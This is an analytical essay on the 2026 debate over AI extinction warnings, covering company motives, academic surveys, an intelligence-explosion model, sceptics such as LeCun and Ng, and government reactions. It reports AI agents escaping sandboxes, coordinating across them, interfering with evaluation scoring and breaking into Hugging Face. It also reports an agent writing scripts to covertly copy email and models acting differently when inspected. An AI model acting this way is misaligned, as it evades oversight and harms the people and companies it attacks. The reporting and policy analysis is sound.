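Anthropic's own proposals offer some evidence on this. In June 2026 it released a regulatory framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Le Pogam's start-up would almost certainly be exempt.

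This counts against the claim that Anthropic wants to burden small firms with paperwork. It is weaker evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to protect its leading position, since a growing company would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. He defends this on security grounds, arguing that a larger American lead would let American companies be more careful, but the measure would benefit Anthropic even if he were wrong.

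Lobbying is better evidence of a company's motives than essays are, because it is less public and costs money. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Bullock suggested that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes to see whether Anthropic would support it, and predicted that it would not.

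That is a good test, because Bullock's prediction could turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic spends heavily to pass such a bill, the suspicion becomes much harder to maintain. If it lobbies against the bill, governments should discount Amodei's essays as a guide to what his company will do. OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own from being classed as high-risk.

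Company heads can reply that a warning may be good for business and still be correct. Academics with nothing to sell have issued much the same warnings, as have many of the companies' own staff. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, but asking the government to be able to slow those companies down seems unlikely to raise the share price.

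### Whether academics know enough

Academics face nearly the opposite suspicion, that they are disinterested but out of date. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the public data on how far AI has automated AI research are mainly test scores, which may not reflect what happens inside companies. Academics who doubted that AI did much of Anthropic's work had little evidence to use until the company included previously unreported internal data in *When AI builds itself*, and they had no independent way to check those figures.

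Company and academic researchers seem to expect different things from AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have been less sceptical because they had seen better systems. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join an AI company, and working there gives them a financial reason to keep believing it.

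Giving outsiders access would help separate these explanations. Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of them, according to the newsletter thezvi. If sceptical academics change their minds after months inside a company, they probably lacked information before, but if they stay sceptical, lack of access was not the main reason for their doubts. Both groups could also usefully record forecasts now about models due next year and compare them with the results.

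CSET observes that people hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so access to new data may not be enough to resolve their disagreement. Academics can also notice that a company's test is badly designed without seeing the unreleased model. And company researchers themselves know little about their rivals' unreleased systems.

### The joint paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, academics and industry figures jointly published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 contributors included the Turing Award winners Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. None of the 22 listed a Chinese institution.

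By an intelligence explosion they mean AI systems speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Whether this could happen through better software alone depends partly on diminishing returns. New ideas get harder to find, but AI systems that do research also enlarge the workforce looking for them. The paper models this with an equation in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort:

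dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. But for two of the three areas, the 90% credible interval includes values of r below 1, at which progress would slow over time. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which might slow progress.

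The estimates rely on rough public measures, such as the number of people who publish papers in a field. To improve them, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Pachocki's and Clark's employers have this information about their own spending. Although both men are co-authors, the paper proposes that policymakers consider requiring companies to report it, which suggests that academics gain little access by writing with company scientists.

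The paper is still more useful to a government than another open letter. Company scientists endorsed the statement that loss of control could lead, at the extreme, to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Academics agreed that the evidence for an explosion was preliminary and sometimes mixed. The group also warned that badly designed controls could let a government slow every company except a favourite, which both the big companies and their critics have reason to fear.

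### Whether the race is a choice

Bengio has argued that the race to build more capable AI is a choice the companies make. Amodei sees much less room to choose. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

Anthropic's delay gives each of them some support. No law required it and there had been no safety incident, so Amodei had a choice. But Freedom Bunker reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single company can choose to go somewhat slower and lose ground to its competitors, but it can't end the race on its own.

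The companies could agree to hold back their products, but such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. By November, lawyers were already advising AI companies on how to limit that risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Bengio's point may therefore be strongest when applied to politics, because companies that say they are forced to race can still choose whether to lobby for rules that would remove that pressure.

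Chan and colleagues mention competitive pressure and address their requests to policymakers, not to the companies. They therefore did not have to settle whether the companies or the race is to blame, and someone with either view could sign what they wrote.

### Promises, assessments and the White House accord

Governments have tended to ask companies for promises and academics for assessments. The Seoul summit drew on both within a few days, through the companies' commitments and the interim report chaired by Bengio. Britain had divided the roles the same way at Bletchley.

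The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits the first half of that pattern. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although his company had signed at Seoul.

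The accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments about outside audits and the role of the board. But the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains no threshold at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Amodei welcomed the accord, but argued in November that one company breaking a voluntary promise would be enough to put the public at risk.

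The American government did not ask academics for its assessment of AI. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The groups it will consult include consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). University scientists are not named, though they could presumably contribute through a public interest group. Judging by the careers described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, all four members of the force have law degrees and none has worked as an AI researcher. Asking academics for an assessment therefore seems to be a practice of particular hosts, especially Britain and the UN, and a government that wants only promises can leave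 them out.

On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to carry out the accord by hiring their outside auditors by the end of the year and aiming for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Some of the auditors may well come from universities. If so, they will have the access that academics usually lack, but they will be working for the companies they audit.

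## Eminent scientists who reject extinction claims

Several prominent AI researchers see no need to slow AI down to prevent a catastrophe. They disagree about a good deal, though the press tends to treat them as a single camp of sceptics. Yann LeCun thinks current systems are not on a path to dangerous autonomy. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford fear that rules written for speculative harms will damage research and open models. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, think that talk of extinction hides what companies are already doing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton take the danger more seriously, but expect AI to change the world over decades.

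Most of these scientists spoke out again in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### LeCun's argument

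LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His argument has five main premises:

1. Outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people already have, and it understands the physical world poorly.
2. Better AI will need a new kind of system and will arrive gradually, field by field, so no superhuman machine will appear suddenly.
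3. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because of how they evolved, and machines have no such history.
4. Engineers can give advanced AI goals and guardrails that keep it under control.
5. When AI agents misbehave, the cause is poor design and oversight, which people can fix.

iNews24 (2026) reported that LeCun made the points about current AI and gradual progress on 12 October in Seoul. His views on domination and guardrails appear in a French summary, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*.

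The exception for mathematics and software is large, because researchers use both to build better AI and hackers need software skills to break into computers. A system that can't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher might still be able to take over a data centre. LeCun does have some support on research. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, listed work concluding that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, although that work rested on only two case studies.

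Yoshua Bengio disagrees with LeCun about speed. He has said that researchers expected advanced AI in decades or centuries, but that "it might be just in a few years" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). LeCun told the Security Council in 2024 that AI would probably surpass human intellect within a decade or two, so their timelines differ less than their public quarrel suggests. Gradual progress gives people time to react, but that helps only if they notice the danger and are willing to stop.

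Geoffrey Hinton counters the premise about domination by warning that even without a malicious user, an AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). A subgoal is a step towards another goal. For example, even without any evolved ambition, a system told to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. LeCun could reply that designers can make obedience part of the goal, which would shift the dispute to his premise about guardrails.

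Bengio objects that nobody yet knows how to build guardrails that a more capable system could not get around. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models which "could evade human control" were coming. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, none of which threatened human survival. The same method works for AI if small failures come first and the fixes still work in more capable systems. LeCun expects both, but Bengio doubts that the fixes would keep working.

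Hinton and Bengio were not answering LeCun directly in these remarks. Hinton also conceded on the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", although he thought a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable. LeCun could reply that ignorance is no reason to choose 10%, but it is no reason to choose zero either.

### What the incidents of 2026 settle

LeCun blames the Hugging Face break-in on the sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain OpenAI's agents. He calls the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed", and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

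He is clearly right that the containment was poor. His other claim depends on what "asked" means. Some of the agents' test tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The agents then found ways to communicate across separate sandboxes, divided the work and tried to interfere with the scoring. OpenAI called their actions unintended, "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations" (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). They may have been doing what OpenAI asked, but in ways OpenAI did not want. The agents attacked another company even though nobody had given them hostile aims, which is fairly good evidence for Hinton's point about subgoals.

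A smaller case fits LeCun's explanation less well. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI was not sure why, but thought the behaviour might come from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. A stronger sandbox might have stopped the email from leaving, but the lack of one does not explain why the agent wrote the scripts. But one puzzling case that did no harm proves little about future systems.

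The incidents therefore weaken the premise that engineers can reliably give AI safe goals, at least with current methods. They do not show that better methods are impossible. They also do not show that people could permanently lose control, since OpenAI contained its agents. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who calls these events "significant loss of control", points out that they have so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

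LeCun benefits financially if investors think the large language models behind today's chatbots are a dead end, because AMI Labs is developing an alternative. Bengio has no comparable stake, because LawZero is a non-profit. LeCun's comments on his opponents' states of mind are less useful than his technical argument. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei was "deluded" and "crazy", but even if that were true, it would not make Amodei's evidence wrong.

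### Ng, Li and the cost of speculative rules

Ng thinks the warnings are mostly self-interested. In New Delhi, he said businesses had three reasons to exaggerate AI's dangers: publicity, investment, and regulation that would stop competitors from giving models away. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng had told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that big companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. LeCun, the other of the two best-known sceptics, disagrees that the warnings help the companies at all. He calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and thinks Amodei is sincerely mistaken.

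Ng's argument about open models is stronger than his argument about motives. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it. A law that made developers responsible for every copy would therefore come close to banning open release, and universities and small companies would lose models they can study and adapt. People who fear misuse see the same fact as a reason for such a law, because nobody can recall a dangerous model either.

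He does accept that AI needs safety work. He wants developers to concentrate on "practical engineering problems" such as testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. But governments can address loss of control as well. Constantin notes that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act covers cyberattacks, accidents in critical infrastructure and unintended problems of control.

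In 2023 Ng estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. That number has no firmer basis than Hinton's estimate of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy, and their objection applies to small estimates as well as large ones.

Li's position is more moderate. In August 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Bengio and Hinton supported. She argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers by making developers liable for other people's misuse and requiring them to be able to shut a model down. The bill's author had already limited the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled, which answered part of her objection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two colleagues to lead a study of what should replace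 it.

Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It also advised lawmakers to consider dangers that nobody had yet observed, because people do not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. Ng would probably have hesitated to endorse that advice. Li rejected a particular safety law without thinking that governments should wait for a disaster.

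In her 2026 interviews, Fei-Fei Li spoke more about the public's relationship with AI than about extinction. In August, iFeng (2026) reported her saying that everyone would lose if the United States failed to show a positive path for AI, and that scientists had not communicated well enough with the public. In a later interview for the Hoover Institution, she said that higher productivity does not automatically bring shared prosperity, and asked for public resources for academia and the public sector (Huxiu, 2026). She also wants people to think of AI as enhancing humans and to stop saying that it will "replace" them (iFeng, *AMD李飞飞首次发声*, 2026).

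Li recorded both later interviews before the chipmaker AMD announced in September that it would buy her company, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion in shares. She is to become AMD's chief scientist when the deal closes. AMD sells AI chips, so she will then have a larger financial interest in the expansion of AI.

### Gebru, Bender and present harms

Gebru became known for research on racial and social bias in AI. She left Google in 2020 in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the limits and risks of large language models that she wrote with Bender and others. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she said that company heads were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing laws (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

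Gebru, Ng and David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, all accuse companies of regulatory capture (The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*), but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Gebru thinks the companies are trying to avoid rules, whereas Ng and Sacks think the companies want rules that will keep competitors out. A company could want both, with light duties for itself and heavy ones for open models. Still, a government that quoted Gebru and Ng together as critics of regulatory capture would misrepresent at least one of them.

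Gebru explains what she wants instead by comparing AI to a bridge. When a bridge collapses, she told WIRED in an interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), people ask who built it so badly, not whether it decided to fall, and builders need permits. Ng similarly says that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in the wall. Although their politics are very different, both would hold companies responsible. The bridge comparison is less helpful for deciding what to inspect, because some AI models behave differently when an inspector is present, and a bridge does not.

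The description of AI as faulty is also less complete than it was, because agents that can coordinate an attack on another company are quite capable, though they may also be unreliable. Gebru can concede this and still reject the companies' account of what they are building, since a system does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous.

Bender has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists believe people from the industry and put critics in the "sceptics box" (Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). Gebru extends the complaint to lawmakers. She says that they act on companies' press releases about mathematical breakthroughs without consulting mathematicians, and that this produces hurried, badly written laws, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*. A committee could address this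 without taking a side in the extinction debate, by asking independent mathematicians about mathematical claims and people who have suffered from biased systems about bias.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, using experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, they remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

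The experiments measured public concern, however, and a summit or a report can cover only so many subjects. The 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on emerging risks, which is close to what Gebru fears, although the UN Panel covers some of those subjects. Military AI is a harder case because the UN Panel is not allowed to study it. The Nation cites reporting from 2024 that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to target in Gaza, a kind of harm that AI causes under human direction. But governments chose to exclude military AI, and there is no sign that warnings about extinction led them to do so.

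### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which they still consider "normal" technologies (Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*). They contrast this view with treating AI like a separate species, as both its most hopeful and its most fearful forecasters do. Their main reason is that more capable systems do not transform an economy until firms reorganise their work and laws and professions adapt. In an interview, Narayanan called existential threats and other feared effects "all valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were studying them, but he expected the effects of AI to take decades (Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*).

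The argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth but less so about loss of control, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory can act without hospitals and law firms adopting it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework held "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Bengio and Narayanan can therefore disagree specifically about whether such a discontinuity will occur, and evidence from inside the companies could eventually settle the question.

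In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the break-ins, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described their view as a middle ground between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They favour making companies liable and raising the standards of the organisations that build AI. A government could adopt both measures without deciding how likely extinction is.

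### Advisers in Paris and elsewhere

These sceptics have also had official platforms. In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then France's prime minister, appointed LeCun, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and others to a committee on generative AI. The committee gave Emmanuel Macron 25 recommendations in March 2024, mostly about investment, training, computing power and access to data. One of its co-chairs, Anne Bouverot, later became Macron's envoy for the Paris summit.

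So LeCun had a clear route to the summit's organisers. But it is hard to credit him with the summit's turn away from catastrophic risks, because he was only one of about fifteen members and France had wanted a national AI industry since well before 2023.

Li spoke at the opening of the Paris summit in February 2025. Days earlier she had written in the Financial Times that AI policy should rest on "science, not science fiction", be pragmatic, and support open-source developers and universities. The declaration that followed emphasised access to AI and left out catastrophic harm. This suited her priorities, but it suited those of the French hosts equally well. Neither she nor LeCun seems to have advised the Indian government on the New Delhi summit a year later. Ng's speech in New Delhi was at a media company's conference.

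Kapoor worked on the International AI Safety Report as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Neither Gebru nor Bender served on the Advisory Body or the UN Panel, although Abeba Birhane, whose research on biased data has much in common with Gebru's, served on the Advisory Body. Critics of corporate power have therefore had less official access than critics of safety laws, perhaps because their demands are less welcome to the companies that hosts want to attract.

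### How evenly researchers divide

When famous scientists disagree, a government that does not want to act can truthfully say that the science is unsettled, name a Turing laureate who agrees, and leave the other side to prove its case. Governments that want to act can use the scientists on the other side in the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders cites "some of the world's leading scientists" when he calls for controls (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). In both cases, the audience hears from a few famous scientists and learns little about what other researchers think.

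*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) is the largest survey on this subject. In late 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Random groups received different versions of the question about catastrophe.

| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
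| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents were therefore split fairly evenly over whether the risk reaches 10%, but not between those who expect extinction and those who dismiss it. Most also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. On the 100-year question, the median answer was 500,000 times Ng's estimate.

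The figures are rough. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. The answers also depended on the wording. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the total, yet its median estimate was twice the median for extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Publishing machine learning papers also does not make someone good at forecasting.

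LeCun has much more support for his view of current technology. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, mostly academics. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think that language models won't reach human-level intelligence and still fear the systems that replace them.

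Severin Field (2025) conducted a smaller survey of 111 AI experts to find the source of the disagreement. Those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Hinton's point that very different goals can lead to the same dangerous subgoals. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Unfamiliarity does not explain LeCun's view, since he knows the arguments well and rejects them.

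All three surveys took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Repeating the 2023 questions with a similar sample would show whether the break-in changed many researchers' minds, and a minister would learn more from the results than from another debate between laureates.

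## When governments dismissed the warnings as alarmism

The American officials who most firmly rejected warnings about AI in 2026 argued that the people giving the warnings were self-interested, that the danger was invented, or that the UN should not be dealing with it. They seem to have made little use of LeCun or Ng, whom they could have quoted in support.

### The messenger, the message and the forum

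Officials aimed the charge of self-interest mainly at company heads. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Vice-President JD Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation. He said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'*). The same day, Donald Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*).

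These two objections conflict, because rules that would bankrupt the companies asking for them would make a poor Trojan horse. Neither objection works against Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who do not run AI companies. An official could more reasonably object that people who design neural networks have no special knowledge of treaties, but that argument seems rare in official statements.

Trump also tried to discredit the scientists by telling the General Assembly on 22 September that "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying the same about AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, traces the figure to a 2018 UN report. That report warned that the world was 12 years from passing 1.5°C of warming, and did not say that everyone would die. Climate scientists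 and AI researchers are also mostly different people.

Trump also rejected the message itself, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". This is a stronger charge than calling it speculative, because a hoax is a deliberate deception, and he offered no evidence of one. Jensen Huang's word, "overblown", is easier to defend, since someone can accept OpenAI's confirmation that its agents broke into Hugging Face and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

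He objected to the forum, saying the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A government could believe every finding of the UN Panel and still say this if it expected the UN to handle the problem badly. Ian Bremmer of Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, thought AI might give the UN one of its most meaningful roles but noted that the UN has limited power.

Trump supported some international action. In September 2025 he had told the same Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, Lokmat Times reports. Within days of the "globalist scheme" speech, he agreed to talks with China on AI. He objected much more to the UN controlling American companies than to governments discussing AI.

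In the same speech, Trump announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence" because it "sounds much better", according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Campaigners use the same term for the systems they want to ban.

### Paris, February 2025

Vance had made a milder version of the case at the Paris summit 19 months earlier. He said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also suggested that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He mainly criticized European regulation, in what Adamson and Madhani (2025) called a widening three-way rift over AI. He did not dispute any particular scientific finding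 or object to the summit itself.

Vance's supporters thought he had corrected an imbalance. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try a new technology without first proving it safe. This position is respectable for most software, because somebody can usually fix a bad product after it fails. It is harder to defend for a system that people might not be able to stop, and Vance did not discuss that case.

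The French hosts gave the warnings much less attention than Britain had at Bletchley, though they did not call them false. The organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI industry, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), and Emmanuel Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". DW reports that in his closing speech he also favoured cutting red tape but said that trustworthy AI still needed regulation. Hosts can use the programme to change the subject without giving the scientists an argument to answer.

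About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette. The United States gave no formal reason. Vance's speech suggests a dislike of regulation, but the US government can hardly have been objecting to warnings of catastrophic or severe risks, because the declaration had dropped the earlier summits' language on them. Reports at the time said American officials had questioned the wording, reportedly including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

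Britain explained that it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Britain therefore objected that the text contained too little about danger, whereas Vance thought there had been too much talk of it.

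Some people doubted the British government's explanation for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to say what the government could disagree with in the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US" (The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025)). Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the refusal as an attempt to please the Trump administration and avoid tariffs, but it questions this "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks for domestic reasons.

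Two other decisions give the government's account some support. Britain signed a separate agreement at the same summit on sustainability, a subject Washington reportedly disliked. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated interest in security. The new name may also have pleased Washington, so the motive remains uncertain.

### Developing countries and the agenda

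Developing countries have mostly complained about priorities. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, that governance meant not only managing risks and rivalries but also providing access for the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in 2024 that AI was creating an "oligopoly of knowledge". In September 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, had rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries.

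These leaders complained that discussing loss of control at a two-day summit leaves less time to discuss who gets computing power, though they did not call the warnings about AI false. The complaint is partly fair for Bletchley, which was built around frontier risks, but in Paris and New Delhi other topics displaced the warnings.

Some developing countries may also fear that safety rules would make the current AI leaders' advantage permanent. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Proposals for an AI agency modelled on nuclear inspections may therefore reassure Indian officials less than Norwegian ones. Xi Jinping appealed to a similar worry in July 2026, when he said no single country should dominate AI.

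Poorer countries also care about loss of control. In the UN Advisory Body's 2024 survey, experts from outside the Western group were more worried about it than those inside. Kenya and South Africa also signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. A loss of control could harm even countries that have no AI laboratories and so could not cause one.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

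The Hugging Face break-in provides a rough test of why governments discounted the warnings. If they did so for lack of evidence, they should have become less dismissive after July. If they did so out of national interest, their language should have depended more on what each country stood to lose.

| Government | Before the break-in | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI is the greatest security challenge of the next decade (July 2026) | The companies' warnings are right and governments must act (September 2026) | Stronger, but in the same direction |
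| United States, on UN control | Rejects centralised control by international bodies (September 2025) | Rejects a "globalist scheme" (September 2026) | Almost none |
| United States, on China | The biggest risk is China getting ahead (June 2026) | Wants incident alerts and shared testing practices, while still competing (November 2026) | Considerable |
| France | Promotes investment (February 2025) | Calls a Security Council meeting on misuse and loss of control (September 2026) | Considerable, but over 19 months |
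| China | AI must remain under human control (September 2025) | AI must remain under human control (November 2026) | Almost none |

Britain's government publicly accepted the warnings. On 23 September its foreign secretary told the Security Council that the founders of the technology had come with a stark warning. "We cannot ignore them", the foreign secretary said, "because they are right" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The day before, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said "we must heed" the warnings, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger", according to Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*.

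Britain was worried about AI before the attack on Hugging Face. On 6 July, five days before the attack began, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade and urged countries to agree on guardrails (The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026)). Her concern, at least in that account, was technology falling into the wrong hands. By September ministers were also asking to see inside the companies, so the break-in may have broadened Britain's concern.

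Trump's language about the UN was nearly the same as Michael Kratsios's a year earlier, and in between the United States had voted against the UN Panel. But his language about the danger became harsher just as the evidence for it improved, which is hard to explain if his reason was a lack of evidence. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Trump gave a different reason, saying he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

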